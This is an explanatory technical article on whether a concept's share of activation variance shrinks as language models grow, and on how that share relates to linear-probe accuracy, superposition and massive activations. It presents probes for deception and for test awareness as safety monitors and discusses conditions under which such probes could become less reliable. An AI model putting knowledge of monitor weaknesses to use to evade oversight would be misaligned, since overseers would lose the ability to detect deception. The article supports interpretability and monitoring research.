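# Does a concept's share of representational variance shrink as models scale?

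## What it means for a concept to be decodable and to hold a share of the variance

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token, and the next layer builds on it. The activation has 768 entries in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. A concept is any property of the input or of the model's state that a person can label, such as whether a statement is true, whether the speaker is lying or whether the prompt is a test.

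A concept's decodability at a given layer is how accurately a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations. Its variance share is the fraction of the variation among activations that goes along with the concept. These two measures can differ greatly. For example, a classifier may be right 98% of the time about a concept that accounts for 0.1% of the variation.

Both properties matter for AI safety. Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples of a concept such as deception and use it as a monitor, but only if the concept is decodable. They also want to find concepts that nobody has labelled, and some methods for doing this start from the directions in which activations vary most. If concepts' shares of the variance shrink as models grow, finding unlabelled concepts could get harder even where monitors trained on labels keep working. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring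 Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) notes that most research on scaling looks at benchmark performance and far less of it at how learned representations change. It lists as an open question whether scaling makes the structure of representations more or less linear.

### Activations, directions and probes

Suppose a researcher runs a few thousand inputs through a model and records the activation vector for each at one layer and one token position. These vectors form a cloud of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The covariance matrix S describes the shape of the cloud. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The sum of the diagonal, written tr(S), is the total variance.

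Principal component analysis (PCA) describes the same cloud with axes chosen to follow its spread. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread most. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variances along the components, from largest to smallest, form the spectrum, and they still add up to tr(S). The low-variance end of the spectrum is its tail.

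According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives sentiment, grammatical number and harmfulness as examples. The dot product of an activation with a concept's direction estimates how strongly the concept is present in that activation. A positive value indicates the concept, and a negative value indicates its absence or its opposite.

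A linear probe is the usual tool for finding such a direction. The researcher labels some inputs and looks for a weight vector w and a threshold such that the dot product of w with the activation exceeds the threshold when the concept is present. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares two methods. The simpler one subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. Logistic regression instead chooses the weights that best classify the training examples, and it can separate classes even when the difference in means separates them poorly. A few examples may be enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives its direction from just 16 pairs of contrasting prompts.

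A probe's accuracy on held-out data is misleading when the concept is rare. If one input in a thousand has the concept, a probe that always predicts "no" is 99.9% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, regardless of the proportion of positive examples. For graded labels, researchers often report forward R², the fraction of the label's variance that a linear regression from the activations explains.

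### Two formulas

Variance share turns that regression round. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, fit a linear regression whose input is the value of a feature and whose outputs are all the entries of the activation. The "representation variance explained by a feature" is the R² of this regression on held-out inputs. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply the same idea to vision models under the name reverse R²:

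R²(reverse) = 1 − E|a − Bz − c|² / E|a − E(a)|²

Here, a is the activation, z is the label or list of labels, B and c are the best-fitting coefficients and intercept, and E is an average over the dataset. The numerator is the variance that remains once the label is known, and the denominator is the total variance, tr(S).

For a yes-or-no concept this simplifies, because the best prediction one can make from the label is the mean activation of its class. Let D be the vector from one class mean to the other, p the fraction of inputs with the concept (its prevalence), and W the covariance within the classes. Then S = W + p(1−p)DD′, and

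variance share = p(1−p)|D|² / tr(S)

Decodability depends on a different combination of the same ingredients:

separability = D′W⁻¹D

The quantity D′W⁻¹D is the squared distance between the class means, measured in units of the spread within classes. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear probe has weights proportional to W⁻¹D. With its threshold halfway between the class means, the probe classifies a fraction Φ(½√(D′W⁻¹D)) of each class correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

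Because of the W⁻¹, separability divides the squared gap between class means in each direction by the within-class variance there, while variance share does not. If the class means differ by 0.1 in some direction and the points of each class scatter with a standard deviation of 0.01, that direction adds 100 to separability but only 0.01 to |D|². A direction with a gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 adds 1 to separability and 100 to |D|². So a probe can get nearly all its accuracy from directions that hold very little of the variance.

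Kutluozen and colleagues construct a limiting case of this. They store k independent labels of unit variance in k entries of the activation, then append M entries, each with variance s² and uncorrelated with the labels. A probe recovers every label perfectly, so forward R² is 1. The labels' share of the variance is k/(k + s²M), which goes to zero as M grows.

They also prove that if the labels have r independent dimensions, their share cannot exceed the variance of the top r principal components divided by the total variance. This ceiling holds because the part of the activation that the labels predict linearly fits in r dimensions, and no r-dimensional subspace holds more variance than the top r components. For a single yes-or-no concept, r is 1, so the ceiling is the first component's share. The ceiling makes shares from different networks easier to compare. For example, a yes-or-no concept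 with a 2% share reaches a twentieth of the maximum if the first component holds 40% of the variance, but half the maximum if it holds 4%.

### A worked example

Suppose the means of the two classes, inputs with the concept and inputs without it, lie 4 units apart. Along the line joining the means, each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, independently of every other direction. A threshold halfway between the means is two standard deviations from each, so it classifies Φ(2) = 97.7% of inputs correctly. If half the inputs have the concept, its variance is ½ × ½ × 4² = 4. The concept's share of the total variance then depends entirely on how much variance comes from everything else.

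| Prevalence | Total variance | Correct in each class | AUROC | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 0.004% |

The extra variance in the second row lies in directions that the probe doesn't use, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. In the third row the concept has become rare, which lowers p(1−p) from 0.25 to about 0.001, while the class means and the scatter are unchanged. Rarity also lowers forward R², from 0.8 in the first two rows to about 0.016 in the third, which is one reason to prefer AUROC for rare concepts such as deception.

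### A smaller share, a lower rank and a weaker signal

Saying that a concept "gets smaller" in larger models could mean that its share of the variance falls, that it moves down the ranking of principal components, or that its signal weakens and probes make more mistakes. People often treat these as the same, but the worked example shows that each can happen without the others.

The total variance is 400. The concept's direction has a variance of 5 (4 from the gap between the classes and 1 from scatter), which leaves 395 for everything else. If all 395 lies along one other direction, the concept's direction is the second principal component. If the 395 is divided evenly among 50 directions, each has 7.9 and the concept's direction drops to 51st. In both cases, the concept's share is 1% and the accuracy is 97.7%. If the variance of the single large direction in the first case rises from 395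 to 3,995, the concept's share falls to 0.1%, but its direction is still second.

Doubling the scatter within the classes from 1 to 2 weakens the signal. Accuracy falls to 84%, but the share only drops from 1% to 0.99%. The added noise can even improve the ranking of the concept's direction, because it raises that direction's variance to 8. In the version with 50 directions of variance 7.9, the concept's direction moves from 51st place to first.

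A concept's position in the spectrum therefore has to be measured separately. Kutluozen and colleagues project activations onto the top m components, rescale each component to unit variance (whitening), and compute reverse R² on the result. This gives the average fraction of each component's variance that is linear in the labels, regardless of how much variance each component carries. When m equals r, they call this measure spectral concentration. They also count how many components are needed to capture 90% of the variance that the labels predict. Plotting the top two components is a much cruder check. Lampinen and colleagues found in a small network that such a plot can miss a feature the network has learned perfectly.

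### Why a probe's weights do not give the share

The fraction of the activations' total variance that lies along a trained probe's weight vector is a legitimate quantity, but it differs from reverse R². The weight vector points along W⁻¹D rather than D, and the variance along any direction includes scatter unrelated to the concept.

Brain imaging researchers meet the same problem when they fit classifiers to many correlated measurements. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* illustrates it with two measurements, one equal to the target minus some noise and the other equal to the noise. Adding them recovers the target exactly, so the ideal decoder gives both a weight of 1, even though the second is unrelated to the target. If the target is +1 or −1 equally often and the noise has a variance of 9, the total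 variance is 19 and the target's share is 1/19, or 5.3%. The variance along the decoder's weight vector is a different quantity, 2.6% of the total. So is the variance along the line between the class means, which is 53% of the total and nearly all noise.

Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs fixes this by turning them back into a pattern. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses this transformation and credits it to Haufe and colleagues. For the ideal linear probe, the product is proportional to D, so it recovers the direction in which the classes differ.

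The gap is large in language models too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weight vector, the pattern and the difference of class means for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The pattern and the difference of class means were nearly identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weight vector and the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights were also less stable when the training questions changed. "Variance along the probe direction" is therefore ambiguous unless the report specifies which vector was used.

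### Choices that change the number

A concept's share of the variance depends on the dataset as well as the model. The formula directly includes the concept's prevalence and everything else that varies between inputs. Truth will take a larger share among short statements about cities than in a sample of web pages, where topic, language and format also vary. Kutluozen and colleagues showed the effect of the dataset without using a network. The labelled factors had a reverse R² of 0.84 on the raw pixels of 3D Shapes, a set of simple renders of a single object, but only 0.17 on their own SVG-World images, which are busier scenes with four people and two animals.

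The share also depends on how the labels are coded, at least for labels with more than two values. For one pretrained vision model on 3D Shapes, reverse R² was 0.56 lower than for an untrained copy when the researchers coded angles as sine and cosine, but 0.08 higher when they coded every factor by its rank. A yes-or-no label has the same share whether it is coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1.

The share can also depend on which token positions are used. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* normally uses the last token of the prompt, but for one model it also averages over all the prompt's tokens. Averaging removes some kinds of variation and keeps others, so it can raise or lower the share. In one vision transformer, Kutluozen and colleagues found a reverse R² of 0.18 at the token that summarises the image and 0.28 for the average over image patches, even though the probe did slightly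 better on the summary token.

Both definitions of variance share require centring, which means subtracting the mean activation first. Without centring, the denominator of reverse R² becomes the average squared length of the activations, so the mean's distance from zero counts as variation. The variance left once the label is known stays the same, so the share comes out too high. Even a label unrelated to the activations would get a positive share.

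Normalisation can change a concept's share of the variance slightly or drastically. Rescaling every entry to unit variance moved the share only from 0.18 to 0.175, but whitening all 768 components of the same activations reduced it to 0.009. The drop is so large because full whitening makes a single concept's share equal to its forward R² divided by the number of dimensions. The share would therefore halve whenever the model's width doubled, even if a probe read the concept equally well. A fall in whitened share across model sizes is close to meaningless unless one corrects for width.

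### Very large activation dimensions

In many language models, a few extreme values can outweigh all of these choices. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found individual entries thousands of times larger than the typical one. (They use "activation" for a single entry, not the whole vector.) In LLaMA2-7B, the largest had a magnitude of 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2, and at most four of about 40,000 entries were extreme. These entries appeared in two fixed dimensions, only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly depended on the text. The model predicted text as well as before when the researchers replaced these entries with their average values, but its predictions collapsed when they set the entries to zero.

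Near-constant values add variance when a few tokens have them and most do not. Suppose the first of every 128 tokens has a value of 2,600 in some dimension and the rest have roughly zero. The variance of that dimension, again given by p(1−p)|D|², is (1/128) × (127/128) × 2,600², or about 52,000. Even if each of the model's other 4,095 dimensions had a variance of 1, a high estimate given a median magnitude of 0.2, together they would add only about 4,000. The concept "this is the first token" would therefore hold most of the variance.

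The effect depends on the layer. In a follow-up, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them, the connections that pass each layer's input forward carry them through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. The researchers could suppress them by changing the architecture's normalisation without making the model worse at predicting text, so these values are a poor guide to what a model represents about its input.

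Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how this affects the spectrum. In the middle layers of the models they tested, the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, it held 5% at the input embedding, 93% at layer 4, 45% at layer 10 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, its share stayed at about 4–5% throughout.

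The choice of tokens can matter just as much. Leaving out the first token of each passage cut the first component's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it barely changed the share, because large values also occur at other tokens. In Qwen3-8B-Base, dropping the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activation vectors cut the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7. If those tokens contributed little to the remaining variance, total variance fell more than 300-fold, and the share of any concept outside that component rose by the same factor.

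Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text-classification tasks in eight models, with and without the first component. Removing it changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy was 86.2% with the component and 86.3% without it, while a probe given only that component reached 39%.

A dominant first component can seriously distort comparisons across model sizes. In their middle-layer measurements, the first component held 93.4% of the variance in Pythia-160M, 96.4% in Pythia-1.4B and 95.7% in Pythia-6.9B. A concept that took exactly 1% of the remaining variance in all three models would have raw shares of 0.066%, 0.036% and 0.043%. Its raw share would fall by nearly half and then partly recover, even though nothing about the concept had changed. Removing the first component, or the tokens that produce it, before computing the total variance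 helps. Dividing by the ceiling does not, because the ceiling for a single concept is the first component's share, which is close to 1 in all three models.

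## Theory: why the share could fall while decodability holds

If a larger model represents everything a smaller one does and more, each old concept becomes part of a larger total, which is a reason to expect its share of the variance to fall. As the worked example showed, this needn't reduce a probe's accuracy if the added variance lies in directions the probe doesn't use.

### The dilution argument

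Suppose an activation is a sum of features:

activation = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

A feature is any property the model represents, whether or not people have a label for it. The vector wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the number xᵢ is how strongly the input has it. If the x's are uncorrelated, the total variance is the sum of Var(xᵢ)|wᵢ|² over all features, even if the vectors are not orthogonal. A feature's share of the variance is its term divided by that sum, so each new feature increases the denominator for all the old ones.

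How far the share falls depends on how much variance the new features add. Suppose the variance of the i-th largest feature is proportional to 1/i^a. A small a means a heavy tail, in which late features are nearly as large as early ones. The table shows the largest feature's share of the variance as a model grows from ten thousand features to a million. The numbers are illustrative and were not measured in any model.

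| a | Share with 10,000 features | Share with 1,000,000 features | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.050% | 10-fold |
| 1 | 10.2% | 6.9% | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 60.80% | 60.79% | almost none |

Every feature's share has the same denominator, the total variance, so adding features shrinks all shares by the same fraction. At a = 1, the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and halving every share would require going from 10,000 features to about 180 million. At a = 0.5, it would require going from 10,000 to about 40,000. Above a = 1, the sum converges, so each share stays above a fixed positive value no matter how many features are added.

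So the argument predicts anything from a collapse to no change, depending on the tail. If a rare feature has a fixed strength when present, its variance is roughly its probability times the square of that strength, so a depends on how quickly features become rarer. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that token frequencies in text follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. If concepts were distributed like tokens and had equal strengths, dilution would be slow. That is a big assumption, since a token is much simpler than a concept such as deception.

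The probabilities of all features add up to k, the average number of features present in one input, so under the same approximation, with equal strengths, the total variance is roughly proportional to k. New features therefore dilute an old concept's share to the extent that they raise k. If a model learned a million extra features that each occurred in one input in a billion, k would rise by only 0.001 and the share would hardly change.

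### Superposition and the number of features

A layer of width d has room for only d vectors at right angles to each other. It can represent more than d features if their vectors overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The usual starting point is *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. The networks rebuilt it with the same vectors they had used to compress it, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

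In one of their examples, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When the features were mostly absent, it stored more than two by letting their vectors overlap. Overlap causes interference, because a feature that is present also affects the readouts of the features it overlaps with. Interference does less harm when features are rare, because overlapping features seldom occur together and the ReLU can remove small false readings. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features began to overlap first. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

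*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that wider networks of this kind represented more features. It varied the width while keeping the data fixed at 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 present on average. At small widths, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As width grew, more features gained vectors of substantial length, until the network represented all 10,000. The width needed to represent them all grew roughly as k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features in the data and k is the average number present. For these settings that is about 265, up to a constant factor. When some features were more frequent than others, the network tended to represent the frequent ones first.

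Guo and colleagues measured vector lengths and loss, not variance shares, but the shares follow from their set-up. If r equally frequent features have vectors of equal length, each has a share of 1/r. Each represented feature's share therefore falls as the network widens and represents more features, until every feature in the data has a vector. Further widening only reduces the overlaps between vectors. If frequencies are unequal, the last features to gain vectors are the rarest and add the least variance, so the decline slows well before it stops.

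It is unclear how far language models are from that end point. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the improvement in larger models to their extra dimensions, which give them room for more features, but it assumes this and does not measure it.

### Width, share and separability

The formulas from the previous section show what dilution does to a probe. Take a concept present in half the inputs, and suppose the scatter within each class has the same variance v in every one of the d dimensions. The total within-class variance is then dv, and the separability D′W⁻¹D is |D|²/v. The concept's own variance is |D|²/4. Writing s for its share and eliminating v gives

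separability = 4ds / (1 − s) ≈ 4ds

for small shares. A share of 1% at width 1,000 and a share of 0.1% at width 10,000 both give a separability of about 40. The best linear probe gets about 99.9% of inputs right in either case.

Under these assumptions, a concept's share can fall in proportion to 1/d with no loss of accuracy. A probe needs a separability of about 10.8, or a share of 2.7/d, to be right 95% of the time. That share is 0.35% at GPT-2's width of 768 and 0.033% at Llama-3.1-70B's width of 8,192. For a concept with prevalence p, the factor 4 becomes 1/(p(1−p)), so a concept present in one input in a thousand needs a far smaller share. At width 1,000, a share of 0.004% gives such a concept the same separability of 40.

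Superposition could produce such a pair of models. Suppose k features of unit strength are present at a time and their unit vectors point in random directions. Their combined variance is about k, spread almost evenly over the d dimensions, so the variance along any one direction is about k/d. A concept with unit strength then has a separability of d/k and a share of p(1−p)/k. With 25 features present at width 1,000, a balanced concept has a share of 1% and a separability of 40. With 250 present at width 10,000, its share falls to 0.1% and its separability is still 40. If the wider model had only 100 features present, the share would be 0.25% and the separability would be 100, so the probe would do better than in the smaller model.

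The number of features per input can also grow faster than the width. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, compares two hypothetical transformers with equal parameter counts, one twice as wide as the other, with a quarter of the layers. Earlier scaling research found that such changes of shape barely affect performance, so Katta assumes that both models learn the same features and spread them equally over their layers. The wide model then has four times as many features per layer and twice as many per dimension. If the number present per input also quadruples, d/k halves. A separability of 40 would then fall to 20, and accuracy would drop from 99.9% to 98.7%.

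Katta used the comparison for a different purpose, to argue that either superposition is an incomplete account of how models represent features or equally good models don't learn the same features. Packing features more densely requires them to be rarer, but a feature's rarity comes from the data and is the same for both models. The count is also open to objection because it assigns each feature to a single layer, while the connections between transformer layers can carry a feature through many. Still, the comparison shows that parameter count is a poor variable for testing dilution, because a model that grows mainly by adding layers may not have more features at each layer.

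### When the background is uneven

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the line between the class means lies along a principal axis of the within-class scatter, the formula still holds with d replaced by the total within-class variance divided by the within-class variance along that line. This ratio equals d when the within-class variance is the same in every direction. It is larger than d if the variance along the line is below the average across directions, and smaller if it is above.

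Suppose a layer of width 1,000 has a within-class variance of 1,000, half of it in ten directions and the other half spread over the remaining 990. Consider a balanced concept with a share of 1%.

| Where the concept lies | Within-class variance there | Separability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even background, for comparison | 1 | 40 | 99.9% |
| One of the 990 quiet directions | 0.51 | 80 | over 99.999% |
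| One of the ten noisy directions | 50 | 0.8 | 67% |

The share and the width are the same in every row, so with an uneven background the share alone is a poor guide to accuracy. On average, an uneven background makes the concept easier to decode. If the concept's direction is random, the expected separability in this example is 79, because almost all directions lie mostly where the background variance is low. This helps explain why Delisle and Tan could remove the dominant first component with almost no effect on probes.

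Even when a concept is decodable in principle from low-variance directions, a probe needs large weights to read it, and researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues saw the effect of this penalty in an untrained copy of the vision model DINOv3-B/16, whose activations had much less total variance than the trained model's. The untrained copy's forward R² for the positions of objects in an image was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation. The trained model's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. If a concept's absolute variance falls with model size, decodability measured with a fixed penalty could fall more because of the probe than because of the model.

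Correlation also makes the arrangement of features uneven. Two features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar vectors, so the presence of one makes the other easier to read. This overlap also makes unfamiliar combinations harder to read. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a readout can't rely on the features that usually occur together. Correlation also changes the share, because the gap between class means includes whatever else tends to occur with the concept.

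### Interference in language models

The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical magnitude of 1/√d, which is 0.036 at width 768 and 0.011 at width 8,192. When features far outnumber dimensions, no arrangement can keep every dot product much smaller than this. The largest magnitude among n unit vectors is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), known as the Welch bound, which approaches 1/√d as n grows.

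Liu and colleagues used this geometry to explain why larger language models have lower loss. They adjusted the amount of superposition in small networks through the training procedure. The loss came mostly from features the network had dropped when superposition was weak, and mostly from interference when it was strong and the network represented every feature. In that case, the loss fell as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies, as expected if it is proportional to the squared overlaps, and fell faster when the frequencies were very unequal.

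In the strongly superposed networks, frequent features had longer vectors than rarer ones and overlapped less, staying close to the minimum overlap that the geometry allows. At width d, up to about d²/2 features could be this well separated, or roughly 295,000 at width 768 and 34 million at width 8,192. Because frequent features have longer vectors, variance falls off more steeply than frequency does, which corresponds to a larger a and weaker dilution. A concept that is rare in ordinary text, such as deception, may have both a small variance and more interference.

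Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of real models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its vector from the matrix that turns the final activation into predictions. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. They then fitted the loss as an inverse power of the width plus a constant for the part that doesn't depend on model size. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

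These exponents describe the loss rather than any concept's share of variance, and the overlaps come from the output matrix, not from the middle layers where researchers usually train probes. The models also become deeper as they become wider, so the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve their small model mathematically and that the layers in between contribute their own losses. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), treats the match as support for an empirical connection whose mechanism is not yet established. For the question of shares, the useful finding is only that wider models seem to have smaller overlaps, which a linear probe needs.

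### How many features a linear readout can serve

Linear probes may not be able to read every feature in a layer that holds far more features than dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which people often conflate. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, the activation's dot product with some probe vector recovers the feature's value to within a tolerance ε. They ask how wide a layer must be to allow both for n features when at most k are present at once.

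A non-linear method that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation can work with a width of order k log(n/k). For linear probes, Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order k² log n is enough and that any arrangement needs nearly that much. The upper bound has a short proof. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k features can disturb a reading by at most ε, and random vectors have overlaps that small once the width is of order (k/ε)² log n. The lower bound is harder to prove because a probe vector need not equal the feature's own vector. Two feature vectors can lie close together and still be perfectly readable, as long as each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's vector.

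The k² comes from demanding that the readout work for every possible combination of features, including the ones whose interference all points the same way. Vompa instead asks for success with high probability on any given combination. Random interference mostly cancels, so it grows with √k and not with k, and a width of order k log n is enough. Without other noise, the bound is

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

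where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a million features with 20 present, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 3,060 dimensions. Guaranteeing every combination by keeping all the pairwise overlaps small would take about 103,000.

The required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. Raising that number from one million to 100 million increases the width from 3,060 to about 3,800, while doubling the number of features present at once doubles it. In theory, then, a model could have vastly more features, each with a small share of the variance, and linear probes could still work. This shows only what is possible, because Vompa assumes random feature vectors and tested the bound numerically on random ones, and training may produce different ones.

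Training may produce features that no linear readout can recover well. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this non-linear superposition. In a minimal example from Shi and colleagues, one dimension stores the difference between two independent yes-or-no features. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear regression never exceeds an R² of ½. Each feature holds half the variance, so a large share here accompanies a mediocre forward R². The first feature scores much better on AUROC, however. A threshold on the stored number identifies it correctly except when both features are present, and if each occurs in 1% of inputs, the AUROC is 0.995.

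### Readout from untrained networks

Everything so far treats a readable concept as something the model has learned to represent. At large widths, that inference is weaker than it looks. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer of random units allows a linear readout of any label that belongs to a certain class of functions of the input. For a single label, the readout has a mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the width reaches

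d = K²R² / (εδ)

K is the largest output a unit can have. R measures how complicated the label is for units of this kind. The proof writes the label as a weighted average over all possible random units, and R bounds the typical size of the weights. A layer with d units is a random sample of these units, so a weighted average over the layer estimates the label, with an error that shrinks as 1/d. If K is 1, R is 2 and the label has unit variance, 800 units are enough for a forward R² of 0.95 with 90% probability. If R is 20 instead, the same guarantee requires 80,000 units.

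Untrained vision transformers behave this way. Kutluozen and colleagues tested untrained copies of three DINOv3 models on the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. Decodability, measured by forward R², rose from 0.45 at width 384 to 0.66 at 768 and 0.74 at 1,024, while the positions' share of variance stayed between 0.023 and 0.024. The largest model also has more layers.

Widening a layer lowers a concept's share of variance only if the added dimensions vary with something new. In the limiting example from the previous section, the labels' share went to zero because every added dimension was unrelated to them. By contrast, when a random layer is widened, the new units come from the same distribution as the old ones. On average they respond to the labels and to everything else in the same proportions, so the share settles at a fixed value. In a simulation with two labels, the share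 in untrained networks levelled off near 0.2, although a probe read the labels almost perfectly once the width reached about 100.

Much of this may not carry over to concepts like truth. Object positions are fairly simple functions of an image's pixels, but whether a sentence is true is not a simple function of its tokens, and R could be so large that no practical width would be enough. Conjunctions of features are an intermediate case. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random one-layer networks make every "A and B" combination of their input features linearly readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. If a model represents "the speaker knows X" and "the speaker denies X", a probe for the conjunction might therefore succeed even if the model never uses the conjunction. So good probe accuracy in a wide model is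 weak evidence about a concept's share of variance and about whether the model uses the concept.

### Which observations would contradict the argument

Dilution assumes that new features add variance and leave the old ones in place. A larger model might instead replace a coarse feature with finer ones. Suppose a small model has one vector for "dog", and a larger one has ten perpendicular vectors of the same length for ten equally common breeds. The total variance hardly changes, but the average dog moves closer to everything else, and the share of "dog" falls tenfold. With an even background of the same strength, the separability of "dog" also falls tenfold. If the breed vectors have a large component in common, neither the share nor the separability falls much. A falling share could therefore come from either replacement or addition, and accuracy at a fixed width helps to distinguish them.

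The argument also assumes that the old concept keeps its strength relative to the other old features. Its absolute strength can't stay fixed in many language models, because a normalisation step rescales each activation to a fixed length before it reaches the next layer. But as Vompa points out, rescaling shrinks signal and interference equally, so it would change neither shares nor separability if it applied the same factor to every input. The assumption about relative strength could easily fail, because a larger model may make more use of whether a statement is true and represent it more strongly, and training pressures such as weight decay can push a useful concept into high-variance directions. If the total variance grows tenfold and the gap between the class means grows by a factor of √10, the concept's share is unchanged.

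Dilution predicts that the shares of all old concepts should fall by the same factor on a given dataset, because they are all divided by the same total. If truth lost nine-tenths of its share between two model sizes while sentiment and grammatical number kept theirs, something other than dilution would have to explain most of the loss. Shares that held steady or rose with width would count directly against the argument, provided that the researchers used the same inputs and removed the dimensions with very large activations. Such results would not contradict dilution in a model with a light-tailed distribution of features, but only because dilution predicts almost nothing in that case.

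Untrained copies of the same models are a useful control. If their shares fell just as much with size, the cause would be the architecture or the measurement, not newly learned features. Decodability needs a separate test, because a share that falls faster than 1/d should lower accuracy if the background variance is spread evenly across directions. If accuracy still held, the concept would have to lie in directions with less scatter than average, which researchers can check by measuring the within-class variance along the line between the class means.

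## Experiments with small networks trained on known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, but in a small network trained on an artificial task, researchers can choose which features the network must compute and check that it computes them. Lampinen and colleagues did this with several kinds of network and found that features the networks had learned equally well could account for very unequal shares of the representational variance.

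### An easy feature and a hard one

Their basic experiment used a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) with four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Its input was a string of random bits, and it had two yes-or-no outputs. The easy output was the value of one input bit. The hard output was the sum of four other bits modulo 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing only three of those bits gives no information about the answer. The remaining bits were noise. In most runs the easy bit appeared in four input positions, to match the four bits behind the hard feature. Using a single copy narrowed the gap between the features only slightly.

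After training, the network produced both outputs with perfect accuracy on new inputs. The researchers measured each feature's share of the variance in the last hidden layer. A single linear step produces each output from that layer, so both features were linearly decodable there, and each determined one output. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature's share was over 50% and the hard feature's was around 5%.

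A plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters, separated only by the easy feature. When the researchers kept only the top two components of one network's activations, its easy output was still perfectly accurate, but its hard output fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components.

They also checked whether the network used the directions they had measured. They took the difference between the activations predicted with and without a feature and added multiples of it to the activation for each test input. Moving along the easy feature's direction could flip the easy output for every input without changing any hard output. Moving along the hard feature's direction could flip the hard output without changing the easy one, unless the move was extremely large. Flipping the hard output took smaller moves, as expected from the hard feature's smaller share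 of the variance. If two balanced features differ tenfold in variance, the class means of the larger one are about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart.

The unequal shares also affected what later classifiers learned. The researchers trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A probe for a hard concept could likewise err by relying on an easier concept that tends to accompany it in the training data.

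### Why some features hold more variance

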